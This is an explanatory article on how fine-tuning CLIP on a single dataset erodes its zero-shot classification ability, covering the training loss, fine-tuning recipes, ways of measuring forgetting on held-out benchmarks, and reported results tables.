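# Loss of zero-shot classification ability when a pretrained model is fine-tuned on one dataset

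## Zero-shot classification and supervised fine-tuning

Before 2021, most image classifiers could recognise only the categories for which their makers had collected labelled examples. CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released that year, has no fixed list of categories. A user types in category names and the model picks the one that best matches the picture, without labelled training images for those categories. Researchers call this zero-shot classification. It works well on everyday subjects but often badly on specialised ones, so people who need accuracy in a specialised field usually train the model further on labelled images from that field. This step, called fine-tuning, raises accuracy on the chosen dataset but often lowers it on others, sometimes to the level of guessing.

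### How CLIP learns from captions

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and captions from the internet. CLIP has two neural networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector, and a text encoder turns a sentence into a vector of the same size. These vectors are called embeddings, and a picture's embedding is also called its features. CLIP rescales every embedding to length one, so the inner product of two embeddings equals the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Training is meant to make a picture's embedding close to that of its own caption and far from those of other pictures' captions.

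Each training step takes a batch of $N$ pairs and compares every image with every caption. Of the $N^2$ similarities, $N$ belong to true pairs. Write $u_i$ for the embedding of image $i$ and $v_i$ for the embedding of its caption. The loss, as Suzuki, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models*, write it in slightly different symbols, is

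$$
\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{\exp(u_i\cdot v_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(u_i\cdot v_j/\tau)}+\log\frac{\exp(u_i\cdot v_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(u_j\cdot v_i/\tau)}\right]
$$

The first fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right caption for image $i$, out of all $N$ captions in the batch. The second is the probability that it gives to the right image for caption $i$, out of all $N$ images. The loss falls as both probabilities approach 1. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect these probabilities. CLIP learns $\tau$ during training, starting from 0.07, and limits it so that the similarities are never multiplied by more than 100.

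This procedure prepares the model for classification without using predefined categories. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, and they point out that each step amounts to a new classification problem with 32,768 categories, each with one example and a description in ordinary language. They had first tried training a model to predict the exact words of each caption, but this was too slow. Matching whole captions to images was about four times as efficient as even a simplified form of word prediction.

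### Choosing among category names

To classify a picture $x$, a user writes a short text $t_c$ for each candidate category $c$, such as "a photo of a dog". The model embeds the picture with the image encoder $f$ and the texts with the text encoder $g$, and returns the category whose text lies closest:

$$
\hat{y}=\arg\max_{c}\; f(x)\cdot g(t_c)
$$

Suppose the candidates are dog, cat and airplane, and a photograph of a dog has cosine similarities of 0.27, 0.24 and 0.18 with the three texts. (All numbers in this example are invented.) The prediction is "dog", which has the highest similarity. To get probabilities, we first multiply each similarity by $1/\tau$, here 100, which gives scores of 27, 24 and 18. These scores, before conversion into probabilities, are called logits. We then exponentiate the logits and divide each result by the sum of the results, which gives about 95% for dog, 5%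 for cat and 0.01% for airplane.

A difference of 0.03 in cosine similarity decided that case. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Don't Stop Learning* that such small gaps make zero-shot ability fragile. Because pretraining never optimised the model for these particular categories, the right answer may score only slightly higher than the others, and a slight change in the weights can change the prediction.

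The decision rule is also a linear classifier, which matters for fine-tuning. If the text embeddings are the columns of a matrix $W$, the product $f(x)^\top W$ gives all the similarities at once. Conventional image classifiers have the same kind of final layer but learn its weights from labelled images, whereas here the text encoder produces them from words. A user can compute $W$ once and reuse it for every image.

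The wording of the label affects zero-shot accuracy. A bare name can be ambiguous, because "boxer" may mean a dog breed or an athlete. Captions are also usually sentences, so a single word is an unusual input for the text encoder. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 percentage points on ImageNet, a standard benchmark with 1,000 categories, by writing "A photo of a {label}." instead of the label alone, and another 3.5 by averaging the embeddings of 80 phrasings. Their best model reached 76.2%, matching the original ResNet-50, which was trained on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet images.

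"Zero-shot" means that nobody supplied labelled training images for the categories being classified. Those categories can still appear in CLIP's training data, whose 400 million captions presumably mention many dogs, for example. Accuracy is lower where the captions gave little help. Radford and colleagues found the model weak on several specialised tasks, including classifying satellite images, detecting tumours in lymph-node tissue and recognising German traffic signs.

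### Fine-tuning on one dataset

Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and continues training on a single labelled collection, the target dataset. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, set out the standard recipe. It attaches a linear classifier $W$, with one column per target category, to the image encoder, and then minimises

$$
\sum_{i}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i)^\top W,\; y_i\big)
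$$

over the labelled images $(x_i, y_i)$. Here $\theta$ stands for the image encoder's weights, and $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. In ordinary fine-tuning, every weight in the image encoder moves along with the classifier, and nothing in the procedure guards against forgetting. (Practitioners often add weight decay, a mild general penalty on large weights, but it does not refer to the model's earlier abilities.) A much lighter alternative, the linear probe, freezes the encoder and trains only $W$.

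Starting the classifier from random values would discard what the text encoder can already supply. *Finetune like you pretrain* (Goyal, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes two common alternatives. One copies the text embeddings of the category names into $W$, so that before the first training step the model gives exactly its zero-shot answers. The other trains a linear probe on the target dataset, uses the result as $W$, and then starts updating the encoder.

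Either way, fine-tuning makes little use of the text encoder, because the target categories are fixed, each has its column in $W$, and the labels reach the loss as numbers. Most recipes therefore freeze the text encoder or drop it altogether. Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) note in *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights* that a model with a task-specific classifier can handle only the task it was tuned on, because new categories can no longer be specified in text. This limitation is separate from any forgetting. Their method keeps the text-derived classifier frozen and trains the image encoder against it, so new categories can still be specified in text.

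Anyone who has kept the original text encoder can reattach it to test how much zero-shot ability remains after fine-tuning. Xia (2026) does this in *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* by comparing image embeddings from the fine-tuned encoder with the original text embeddings of "a photo of a {class}".

Freezing the text encoder does not protect zero-shot ability. Ding and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on 80 kinds of everyday object and then tested it on 351 ImageNet categories, where its accuracy had been 62.6%. Accuracy fell to 56.4% when they trained only the text encoder, to 44.2% when they trained both encoders, and to 38.8% when they trained only the image encoder. The text-only version kept more of its zero-shot accuracy partly because it adapted less to the target task, which it also learned less well. The other two versions reached nearly the same target accuracy, about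 74%, but the one with the frozen text encoder lost more zero-shot accuracy.

The dog, cat and airplane example shows how this can happen. Let the target dataset contain only dogs and cats, and let $W$ start from their text embeddings, $w_{\text{dog}}$ and $w_{\text{cat}}$. For a photograph of a dog with embedding $u$, the gradient of the loss is

$$
\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial u} = -s\,p_{\text{cat}}\,(w_{\text{dog}}-w_{\text{cat}})
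$$

where $s$ is the scaling factor on the similarities and $p_{\text{cat}}$ is the probability that the model wrongly gives to "cat". Training moves against the gradient, so it shifts the dog photograph toward the text for dog and away from the text for cat. The text for airplane appears nowhere in the formula. But the encoder has no separate set of weights for airplanes. An update that moves dog photographs moves airplane photographs too, in a direction that the loss does nothing to control. The similarities might change like this:

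| Photograph | Stage | "dog" | "cat" | "airplane" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Before | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.18 | Dog |
| Dog | After | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.19 | Dog |
| Airplane | Before | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.24 | Airplane |
| Airplane | After | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.21 | Dog |

The text embeddings have not changed. The model now classifies the dog photograph correctly with near certainty, but it assigns about 88% probability to "dog" for the airplane photograph, which it used to classify correctly. Airplane is an absent class, meaning a category that the pretrained model could recognise but that the target dataset lacks. Suzuki and colleagues use a similar illustration and add the damage that occurs under domain shift, where the same category appears in a different style or setting. For example, a model tuned on photographs of dogs gets worse at recognising sketches of dogs.

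Although the model misclassifies the airplane, its encoder may still place airplane photographs close together and well apart from dogs, but no longer near the text "a photo of an airplane". Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023) make this point in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution* and recommend training a new linear probe to check whether the classes are still separable.

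Because weights are shared, training can also improve accuracy on categories it did not include. Ilharco and colleagues split the ten categories of EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, into two halves and applied their method to one. Accuracy on the other half rose by 7.3 points. An update may therefore help related categories while harming distant ones, so the measured effect depends on the categories tested.

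### Catastrophic forgetting, old and new

Researchers observed this kind of forgetting long before CLIP. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small neural network to add one to other numbers, then taught it to add two, and found that it abruptly lost the ability to do the first set of sums. French's review *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (1999) credits them and Roger Ratcliff, who reported similar results soon afterwards, with bringing this "catastrophic" forgetting to researchers' attention.

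McCloskey and Cohen could measure forgetting completely because they had the full list of sums. The same was roughly true of later image classifiers, since someone who trained a network on ImageNet and then on another dataset could rerun the ImageNet test. Mukhoti and colleagues argue that this is not possible for models like CLIP, which learned from hundreds of millions of captions without a list of categories, and whose training data is often unavailable to outsiders. Nobody can list everything such a model could recognise before fine-tuning, so its exact losses cannot be measured. Researchers instead compare its results before and after fine-tuning on a sample of held-out benchmarks (datasets not used in fine-tuning). They report either retention, the percentage of the original accuracy that remains, or the change in linear-probe accuracy.

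The missing list of categories also rules out some established remedies. Replay, a common one, stores a few examples of each old category and mixes them into the new training. Ding and colleagues observe that CLIP has no explicit categories to store examples of, and covers far too many visual concepts in any case. Other methods estimate how much each weight mattered to the old task and protect the important ones, but this requires information from the original training run that is very costly to reproduce.

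### What is at stake in practice

Suzuki and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP model on FMoW (Functional Map of the World), a dataset of satellite images labelled with 62 types of land use and building, such as hospitals. The model's accuracy on FMoW rose from 20.4% to 68.5%, but its average zero-shot accuracy on ten other datasets, which include food, pets, flowers and aircraft, fell from 66.0% to 44.6%.

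Keeping the original weights and running two models side by side is reasonable when each image comes with a clear indication of which model should handle it. It is awkward when images come mixed, and it doesn't help when a single model has to accumulate knowledge. Mukhoti and colleagues give the example of medical models, which need regular updates for new diseases and treatments but must stay reliable on the old ones. Retraining from scratch on the old and new data together would avoid the problem, but Ilharco and colleagues say that training a large image-text model can take up to hundreds of thousands of GPU hours.

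### Rival accounts of the cause

Researchers disagree about why the loss occurs. Xia cites Kumar and colleagues for the view that fine-tuning distorts the pretrained features. An opposing explanation is that the features largely survive, but the logits for classes absent from the fine-tuning data become too low to compete with those for the target classes. Others suspect the training signal, because a class label carries much less information than a caption. Consistent with this, Goyal and colleagues got better results by writing the labels as captions and continuing to train with CLIP's contrastive loss. Xia's experiments support the idea that how much zero-shot ability is lost depends on how far fine-tuning moves the weights, and in which layers. Wortsman and colleagues found that averaging the weights of the pretrained and fine-tuned models recovers accuracy under domain shift while reducing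 accuracy on the target dataset little or not at all. This suggests that at least some of the lost ability can be recovered by a simple change to the fine-tuned weights.

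## How forgetting is measured on held-out benchmarks

Researchers test these accounts by measuring how much accuracy a fine-tuned model has lost on held-out benchmarks. They do this in several ways, and the same model can look badly damaged by one measure and almost unharmed by another.

### Zero-shot accuracy before and after

The most direct measure is the drop in zero-shot accuracy. Let $\theta_0$ be the pretrained weights and $\theta$ the fine-tuned ones, and let $A(\theta, D)$ be the percentage of test images in benchmark $D$ that the model classifies correctly from category names alone. The drop, in percentage points, is

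$$
\text{drop} = A(\theta_0, D) - A(\theta, D)
$$

Retention turns the same two accuracies into a ratio:

$$
\text{retention} = 100 \times \frac{A(\theta, D)}{A(\theta_0, D)}
$$

Xia reports retention, the share of a model's original accuracy that remains after fine-tuning. In one experiment, CLIP scored 61.33% on CIFAR-100, a benchmark with 100 everyday categories, before fine-tuning on the satellite images of EuroSAT. Its retention afterwards was 41.2%, so its accuracy had fallen 36 points to about 25.3% (0.412 × 61.33). This was still far above the 1% expected from random guessing.

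Retention makes it easier to compare benchmarks of different difficulty. Ten points are half of what CLIP could do on a benchmark where it started at 20%, and about a tenth where it started at 97%. But retention does not reach zero when the ability is gone, because a model that has forgotten everything still gets some answers right by luck. With ten categories, luck gives 10%, so a model that started at 88% would still show 11% retention. Two categories are worse. PCAM, a benchmark of lymph-node tissue, asks only whether a tumour is present. Yu, Zhang and Xu (2024), in *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness...*, report that CLIP scored 52.09% on it before any fine-tuning. A model that guessed every time would "retain" 96% of that. Subtracting the chance rate $c$ from both accuracies removes the problem:

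$$
\text{corrected retention} = 100 \times \frac{A(\theta, D) - c}{A(\theta_0, D) - c}
$$

In the CIFAR-100 example the correction hardly matters (40.2% instead of 41.2%), since the chance rate there is only 1%.

The starting accuracy also varies between papers. For CIFAR-100, Xia reports 61.33%, Yu and colleagues report 60.45%, and *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) reports 57.14%. Dividing 25.3% by 57.14% would give a retention of 44%. The accuracies before and after fine-tuning should therefore come from the same code, with the same prompts and image processing.

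Results also vary between repeated runs. The 41.2% is a mean over three runs with different random seeds, with a standard deviation of 2.3, or about 1.4 points of accuracy. The sampling error from CIFAR-100's 10,000 test images is smaller, about 0.4 points. If two methods are each run only once, a difference of one or two points is weak evidence that one forgets less.

### What a linear probe measures

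A fall in zero-shot accuracy does not show whether the encoder has stopped separating the categories or has only moved them away from their names, which is why Mukhoti and colleagues use linear probes. For CIFAR-100, this means fitting a linear classifier to the frozen features of the 50,000 training images and measuring its accuracy on the test images. Doing this once with the pretrained encoder $f_{\theta_0}$ and once with the fine-tuned encoder $f_\theta$ gives the linear-probe change:

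$$
\Delta_{\mathrm{LP}}(D) = A_{\mathrm{LP}}(f_\theta, D) - A_{\mathrm{LP}}(f_{\theta_0}, D)
$$

The change in probe accuracy is the accuracy after fine-tuning minus the accuracy before, so a negative number means forgetting. A positive number means that training on one dataset made the features more useful for another. This benefit can occur in only one direction. With a feature-preserving method that Mukhoti and colleagues propose, fine-tuning on EuroSAT raised probe accuracy on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, by 3.03 points, but fine-tuning on SVHN lowered probe accuracy on EuroSAT by 0.78 points.

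The formula needs a change when a model goes through several datasets in turn. Let $f_0$ be the pretrained encoder and $f_k$ the encoder after the $k$-th round of fine-tuning. Mukhoti and colleagues then compare the last encoder with the best earlier one:

$$
\Delta_{\mathrm{LP}}(D) = A_{\mathrm{LP}}(f_k, D) - \max_{i<k} A_{\mathrm{LP}}(f_i, D)
$$

Suppose the model learns to recognise traffic signs in the second round of fine-tuning and loses that ability in the third. This version counts the loss, but a comparison with the pretrained model alone could miss it, because the pretrained model was never good at recognising traffic signs.

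A probe is a lenient test because it is trained on labelled examples of the categories, so it can succeed on categories that the model can no longer match to their names. Zero-shot accuracy is the relevant measure for a user who has only the names. A probe also needs labelled training images for every benchmark, which specialised fields may not have.

*Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated* (Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) tests the encoder's features with a nearest-class-mean classifier. This classifier averages the features of some labelled images from each category and assigns each test image to the category with the closest average. Since it has no weights to fit, its accuracy depends only on the encoder's features.

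### The list of candidate names

A zero-shot classifier always chooses from a list, and the length of the list can decide whether forgetting shows up at all. Mai and colleagues therefore define accuracy with two sets: $\mathcal{A}$, the categories that the test images come from, and $\mathcal{B}$, the candidates. Let $n(\mathcal{A})$ be the number of test images from $\mathcal{A}$, and $n_{\mathcal{B}}(\mathcal{A})$ the number of those that the model gets right when it chooses among the names in $\mathcal{B}$. Then

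$$
\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathcal{A}/\mathcal{B}} = \frac{n_{\mathcal{B}}(\mathcal{A})}{n(\mathcal{A})}
$$

Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the classes in the target dataset, $\mathcal{U}$ the classes absent from it, and $\mathcal{Y}$ their union. $\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathcal{U}/\mathcal{Y}}$ is the accuracy on absent classes when the model chooses among all classes, and $\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathcal{U}/\mathcal{U}}$ is the accuracy when it chooses only among the absent ones.

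In the earlier invented example, after fine-tuning on dogs and cats, the airplane photograph had a similarity of 0.23 with "dog", 0.21 with "airplane" and 0.15 with "cat". We can add "ship", a second class absent from the fine-tuning data, with a similarity of 0.16. The model wrongly answers "dog" if all four names are candidates, but correctly answers "airplane" if the only candidates are "airplane" and "ship".

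Mai and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on a random half of the categories in each of eight datasets from the VTAB collection. When the model chose among all of a dataset's categories, average accuracy on the absent half fell from 57.4% to 39.1%, while accuracy on the trained half rose from 59.3% to 86.4%. Accuracy on the two halves together rose from 58.3% to 62.8%, so the combined figure alone would not have revealed the loss. Across their experiments, accuracy on the absent categories held steady or rose when those were the only candidates.

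Held-out benchmarks usually resemble the easier of these two conditions. When Xia tests a EuroSAT-tuned model on CIFAR-100, the candidates are only the CIFAR-100 names, so the model cannot make the mistake in the airplane example, where it answered with a category from its target dataset. Someone who needs the old and new categories in a single list may therefore lose more than the benchmark figure suggests.

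Mai and colleagues also measure performance across the range of trade-offs between trained and absent classes. They add a constant to the logits of all absent classes and vary it. A large constant favours the absent classes, and a small one favours the trained classes. Each value gives a pair of accuracies, $\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathcal{S}/\mathcal{Y}}$ and $\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathcal{U}/\mathcal{Y}}$, and the area under the curve of these pairs summarises how well the model can do on both groups.

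### New categories and domain shift

A held-out benchmark can test for the loss of classes absent from the target dataset or for damage under domain shift. *Fine Tuning without Catastrophic Forgetting via Selective Low Rank Adaptation* (Akbarian Bafghi, Bagwell and colleagues, 2025) defines both cases. A benchmark for new categories shares no categories with the target dataset. A benchmark for domain shift has the same categories as the target dataset, but its images come from a different distribution. $P(X)$ changes and $P(Y \mid X)$ does not, which means the correct label for any given image stays the same.

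A benchmark's type therefore depends on the dataset used for fine-tuning. ImageNet-R, which shows 200 ImageNet categories as paintings, cartoons and other renditions, tests domain shift when the model was tuned on ImageNet. Xia applies it to models tuned on EuroSAT, where it tests categories that EuroSAT does not contain, shown in unusual styles.

Accuracy under domain shift and accuracy on zero-shot tasks can move in opposite directions. Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues fine-tuned all of CLIP on ImageNet with the caption-based loss of Goyal and colleagues. Performance improved on ImageNet and under domain shift, but fell by an average of 16.24% on zero-shot tasks, which were classification with new categories and retrieval (matching images with their captions). Good results under domain shift are therefore not evidence that a model can still classify other categories. Many papers report both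 as "out-of-distribution" performance, which makes it easy to mistake one for the other.

### Four common benchmarks

Studies in this area often use the same four general benchmarks. Yu and colleagues measured the accuracies below before fine-tuning ViT-B/32, a mid-sized version of CLIP that divides each picture into patches of 32 by 32 pixels. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) gives figures within 0.03 points of these.

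| Benchmark | Categories | Image size in pixels | Origin of the images | CLIP before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 animals and vehicles | 32 × 32 | Tiny Images, a collection of web thumbnails | 88.06% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100, including animals, plants, people and household objects | 32 × 32 | Tiny Images | 60.45% |
| Caltech101 | 101 kinds of object | Varies, roughly 300 × 200 | Web image searches | 85.34% |
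| STL10 | 10 animals and vehicles | 96 × 96 | ImageNet | 97.04% |

CIFAR-100 can reveal small changes in a model. Some of its categories are similar, such as maple, oak and willow trees, so a small shift in the embeddings can change the predicted category. CLIP's accuracy before fine-tuning is only about 60%, so it can rise as well as fall. Enlarging the dataset's tiny images to CLIP's input size of 224 by 224 pixels also blurs them. A lower score can therefore mean that the model has lost the ability to recognize some categories, or that it has become worse at classifying blurred images.

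CIFAR-10 contains the same kind of images as CIFAR-100 and adds little when CIFAR-100 is already in use. Xia ranked fine-tuning runs by their retention on each benchmark and found a rank correlation of 0.971 (1 would mean an identical order), so Xia does not count CIFAR-10 as separate evidence.

STL10 shares nine of its ten categories with CIFAR-10 (it has monkeys where CIFAR-10 has frogs), but its images are sharper. If accuracy falls on CIFAR-10 but holds up on STL10, the likely problem is therefore low resolution. STL10 is less informative on its own because CLIP starts with such high accuracy that there is little room for improvement, and real damage can look small. After Yu and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on Tiny-ImageNet, a low-resolution subset of ImageNet with 200 categories, its STL10 accuracy was 93.78%. The model had kept 96.6% of its original accuracy, but its error rate had doubled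 from about 3% to 6%. A large drop on STL10 is serious because it means the model has trouble distinguishing categories as different as horses and ships.

Caltech101 images are of ordinary size, and most show one object in the middle of the frame. The categories are varied and mostly easy to tell apart, from accordions to Windsor chairs. Some have hundreds of images and others only a few dozen, so a plain average over images weights the large categories more heavily.

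None of the four benchmarks reliably tests unseen categories. When the target dataset is ImageNet, Mukhoti and colleagues leave both CIFAR sets out of their measure of forgetting because, they say, all the CIFAR classes are also ImageNet classes. That is not quite true, since CIFAR-100 includes "man", "woman" and "baby", which ImageNet's 1,000 categories do not. But the overlap is large, and the same objection applies to STL10, whose pictures come from ImageNet. These benchmarks mostly test domain shift after fine-tuning on ImageNet, but come much closer to testing new categories after fine-tuning on EuroSAT, although EuroSAT and CIFAR-100 both have a "forest" category.

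Forgetting can look less severe when a held-out benchmark shares categories with the fine-tuning data. In *Targeted Forgetting of Image Subgroups in CLIP Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied how to make CLIP forget chosen images. As one baseline, they fine-tuned a version of CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder on the nine CIFAR-10 categories other than airplanes. Its accuracy on Food101, a benchmark of 101 dishes, fell from 60.9% to 1.1%, about the same as guessing. On STL10, where eight of the ten categories were among the nine used for fine-tuning, accuracy fell from 92.0% to 41.7%.

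### How unevenly benchmarks respond

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, report a comparison in which the choice of benchmark matters a great deal. They fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet in several ways. One model trained on the ordinary images. Another used an adversarial method called TeCoA: before each update, an algorithm altered every training image very slightly, by at most 1/255 of the brightness range at each pixel, in whatever way most increased the model's error. The model then learned to classify the altered images. Both models had the following accuracies on unaltered test images:

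| Benchmark | Trained on ordinary ImageNet images | Trained on altered ImageNet images (TeCoA) | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 62.81% | 41.27% | −21.54 |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.18% | 72.02% | −16.16 |
| STL10 | 97.09% | 92.25% | −4.84 |
| Caltech101 | 83.98% | 82.61% | −1.37 |

The paper labels the first of these models "CLIP", but it has already been fine-tuned. The differences therefore show the effect of the altered images rather than of fine-tuning itself, and adversarial training is not ordinary fine-tuning. The table shows that the same change in training can affect accuracy on four benchmarks very differently. A researcher who tested only Caltech101 would have reported almost no effect. CIFAR-10 and STL10 have nearly the same categories, so the gap between them suggests that low resolution accounts for much of the drop in CIFAR accuracy.

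Caltech101 is not always so stable. In Yu and colleagues' Tiny-ImageNet experiment, accuracy fell 6.7 points on Caltech101 and 6.2 on CIFAR-100. Caltech101 still retained a larger share of its original accuracy (92%, compared with 90%) because CIFAR-100 started lower. Results on Food101 vary even more. It kept only 56% of its accuracy in that experiment, far less than CIFAR-100, whereas Xia's EuroSAT-tuned models kept 83.6% on Food101 and 41.2% on CIFAR-100. Which benchmark suffers most depends on the target dataset and the training method, so a single benchmark cannot measure forgetting in general.

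### Misleading averages

Many papers report average accuracy over several benchmarks, but the average depends on which datasets are included. Yu and colleagues report that mean accuracy over 16 datasets fell from 64.42% to 54.37% after fine-tuning on Tiny-ImageNet, a drop of about 10 points. The 16 include Tiny-ImageNet, where accuracy rose by 22 points. The mean drop over the other 15 is about 12 points. Even this mean describes few of the datasets well, since accuracy fell by less than 4 points on CIFAR-10 and by almost 37 on Food101.

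The choice of held-out benchmarks can more than double the apparent forgetting. Mukhoti and colleagues report two averages for what appears to be the same model, CLIP ViT-B/32 after ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet, since its ImageNet accuracy is 82.02% in both places. The mean change in linear-probe accuracy is −1.26 points over seven benchmarks, but −3.02 points over the five that remain when car models and handwritten digits are left out.

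Averaging ratios can also hide forgetting, because a gain on one benchmark can cancel a loss on another. To prevent this, Zhang, Liu and colleagues divide accuracy after training by accuracy before and count any result above 1 as exactly 1. Their overall score also measures how well the model forgets the chosen images and retains the rest of CIFAR-10. The model that had dropped to guessing on Food101 had also lost nearly all its accuracy on ImageNet, yet it scored 35.4 out of 100, mostly from full marks on the two CIFAR-10 measures.

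### Prompts and missing corrections

Changing the wording of the prompt can change accuracy as much as the forgetting under study does. Zhang, Huang and colleagues tested one fine-tuned model with 13 phrasings. Its CIFAR-100 accuracy was 57.20% with "This is a photo of a {label}" and 50.97% with "a photo of my {label}". This 6.2-point gap is as large as the CIFAR-100 loss in the Tiny-ImageNet experiment. A comparison is fair only if it uses the same prompts before and after fine-tuning.

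Using identical prompts only partly removes the problem. The better of those two phrasings was also used in fine-tuning, so part of its advantage may come from training. A test that uses only the training prompt could therefore make retention look better than it would be for a user who phrases prompts differently. Repeating the comparison with several phrasings can check for this. Xia did so with an ensemble of seven prompts, and the methods stayed in the same order.

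Models fine-tuned with LoRA (low-rank adaptation) bring a risk of testing the wrong model. LoRA leaves each original weight matrix $W_0$ frozen and learns a correction to it, so that the layer uses

$$
W = W_0 + AB
$$

If $W_0$ has $m$ rows and $n$ columns, $A$ is $m \times r$ and $B$ is $r \times n$, with $r$ much smaller than $m$ and $n$. For a 768 × 768 matrix and $r = 8$, training adjusts 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824. The correction $AB$ is often stored in a separate file. An evaluation script that loads the standard CLIP weights and omits $AB$ will run without an error, but as Xia warns, it measures the pretrained model. Retention will then be 100% on every benchmark, and LoRA will seem to have prevented all forgetting.

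High retention alone does not prove that a script failed to load the LoRA corrections. In Xia's experiments on pet breeds, LoRA models with the corrections properly loaded retained between 97.7% and 100.8% of their CIFAR-100 accuracy. A better check is to compare the embeddings of a few images under the pretrained and fine-tuned models. If fine-tuning changed the encoder at all, the embeddings should differ. This check can also catch a script that fails to load the projection, the last layer of the image encoder, which maps its output into the space shared with the text embeddings. The script needs to load this layer because Xia's LoRA runs trained it too.

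## How much accuracy ordinary fine-tuning costs

Ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet cuts CLIP's average zero-shot accuracy on other datasets roughly in half. Han, Lin and colleagues (2024) measured this with CLIP ViT-B/16 in *Anchor-based Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language Models*. After ten passes through the training images, accuracy on ImageNet rose from 68.3% to 81.3%, while average accuracy on ten held-out benchmarks fell from 66.6% to 35.7%.

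### ImageNet as the target

The ten benchmarks suffered very unequally:

| Benchmark | Categories | Before | After | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Pets | Cat and dog breeds | 88.9% | 80.2% | 90% |
| Caltech101 | Everyday objects | 89.3% | 78.8% | 88% |
| DTD | Textures | 46.0% | 29.7% | 65% |
| UCF101 | Human actions | 69.8% | 44.3% | 63% |
| SUN397 | Scenes | 65.2% | 39.3% | 60% |
| Food101 | Dishes | 89.2% | 37.3% | 42% |
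| EuroSAT | Land seen by satellite | 54.1% | 15.4% | 28% |
| Flowers102 | Flower species | 70.4% | 16.0% | 23% |
| FGVC-Aircraft | Aircraft models | 27.1% | 4.7% | 17% |
| Stanford Cars | Car models | 65.6% | 10.8% | 16% |

Overlap with ImageNet probably explains much of this order. ImageNet has more than 100 dog breeds and hundreds of everyday objects, so training on it covers much of what Oxford Pets and Caltech101 test. It has hardly any flower species, and its car categories are broad types such as "minivan", whereas those in Stanford Cars are specific makes and models. EuroSAT has only ten categories, so 15.4% is not far above guessing.

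Under domain shift, the same fine-tuned model lost much less accuracy. Its average on five variants of ImageNet fell from 58.4% to 54.6%. Accuracy rose by 9.3 points on one of them, ImageNet-V2, which was designed to closely resemble the original ImageNet test set, and fell by an average of about 7 points on the other four. Han and colleagues also fine-tuned on the photographs in DomainNet, which shows the same categories in several styles. Average accuracy on its sketches, paintings, clip art and infographics fell by only 2 points. These losses are presumably smaller because fine-tuning still teaches the model about the categories in the test, which offsets some of the damage.

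In 2025, Suzuki and colleagues reported the same ten fine-tuned accuracies to the decimal, so their table appears to repeat this result rather than independently confirm it. They also fine-tuned the same type of model on iWildCam, a set of photographs of 182 animal species taken by automatic cameras in the wild. This lowered the ten-benchmark average from 66.0% to 50.2%, compared with 44.6% in the FMoW experiment described earlier. Fine-tuning on either dataset reduced accuracy less than fine-tuning on ImageNet, even though both datasets are narrower. One possible reason is that ImageNet has many more training images, so ten epochs on it update the weights many more times.

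### From handwritten digits to everyday objects

Fine-tuning on some datasets can destroy nearly all of the zero-shot ability that a benchmark measures. In *Investigating the Catastrophic Forgetting in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhai, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the image encoder of CLIP ViT-L/14, a larger model, on four datasets in turn. The two not yet mentioned are MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and miniImageNet, which contains 100 of ImageNet's categories. Each cell below gives the accuracy after 5 epochs and then after 15.

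| Fine-tuned on | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | miniImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original CLIP) | 77.4% | 95.4% | 76.1% | 78.5% |
| MNIST | 99.8%, 99.8% | 11.8%, 9.2% | 2.9%, 1.0% | 1.0%, 1.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 17.4%, 9.9% | 99.7%, 99.4% | 46.2%, 11.0% | 27.1%, 5.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.9%, 39.6% | 91.6%, 85.9% | 98.3%, 99.3% | 62.6%, 46.6% |
| miniImageNet | 72.9%, 30.9% | 89.2%, 87.2% | 65.7%, 56.4% | 98.6%, 99.0% |

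Random guessing gives 10% accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100 and miniImageNet. Five epochs of fine-tuning on MNIST therefore brought the model close to chance on the other three datasets. Fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 or miniImageNet reduced accuracy on other datasets far less, especially on CIFAR-10, whose categories are broad and mostly easy to tell apart.

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are useful to compare because each has 50,000 training images of the same size and general kind. They differ mainly in their categories, with ten in CIFAR-10 and a hundred in CIFAR-100. After 15 epochs on CIFAR-100, the model still scored 85.9% on CIFAR-10, but after 15 epochs on CIFAR-10 it scored only 11.0% on CIFAR-100. Learning to separate ten categories does not require the model to keep finer distinctions, such as the one between maples and oaks.

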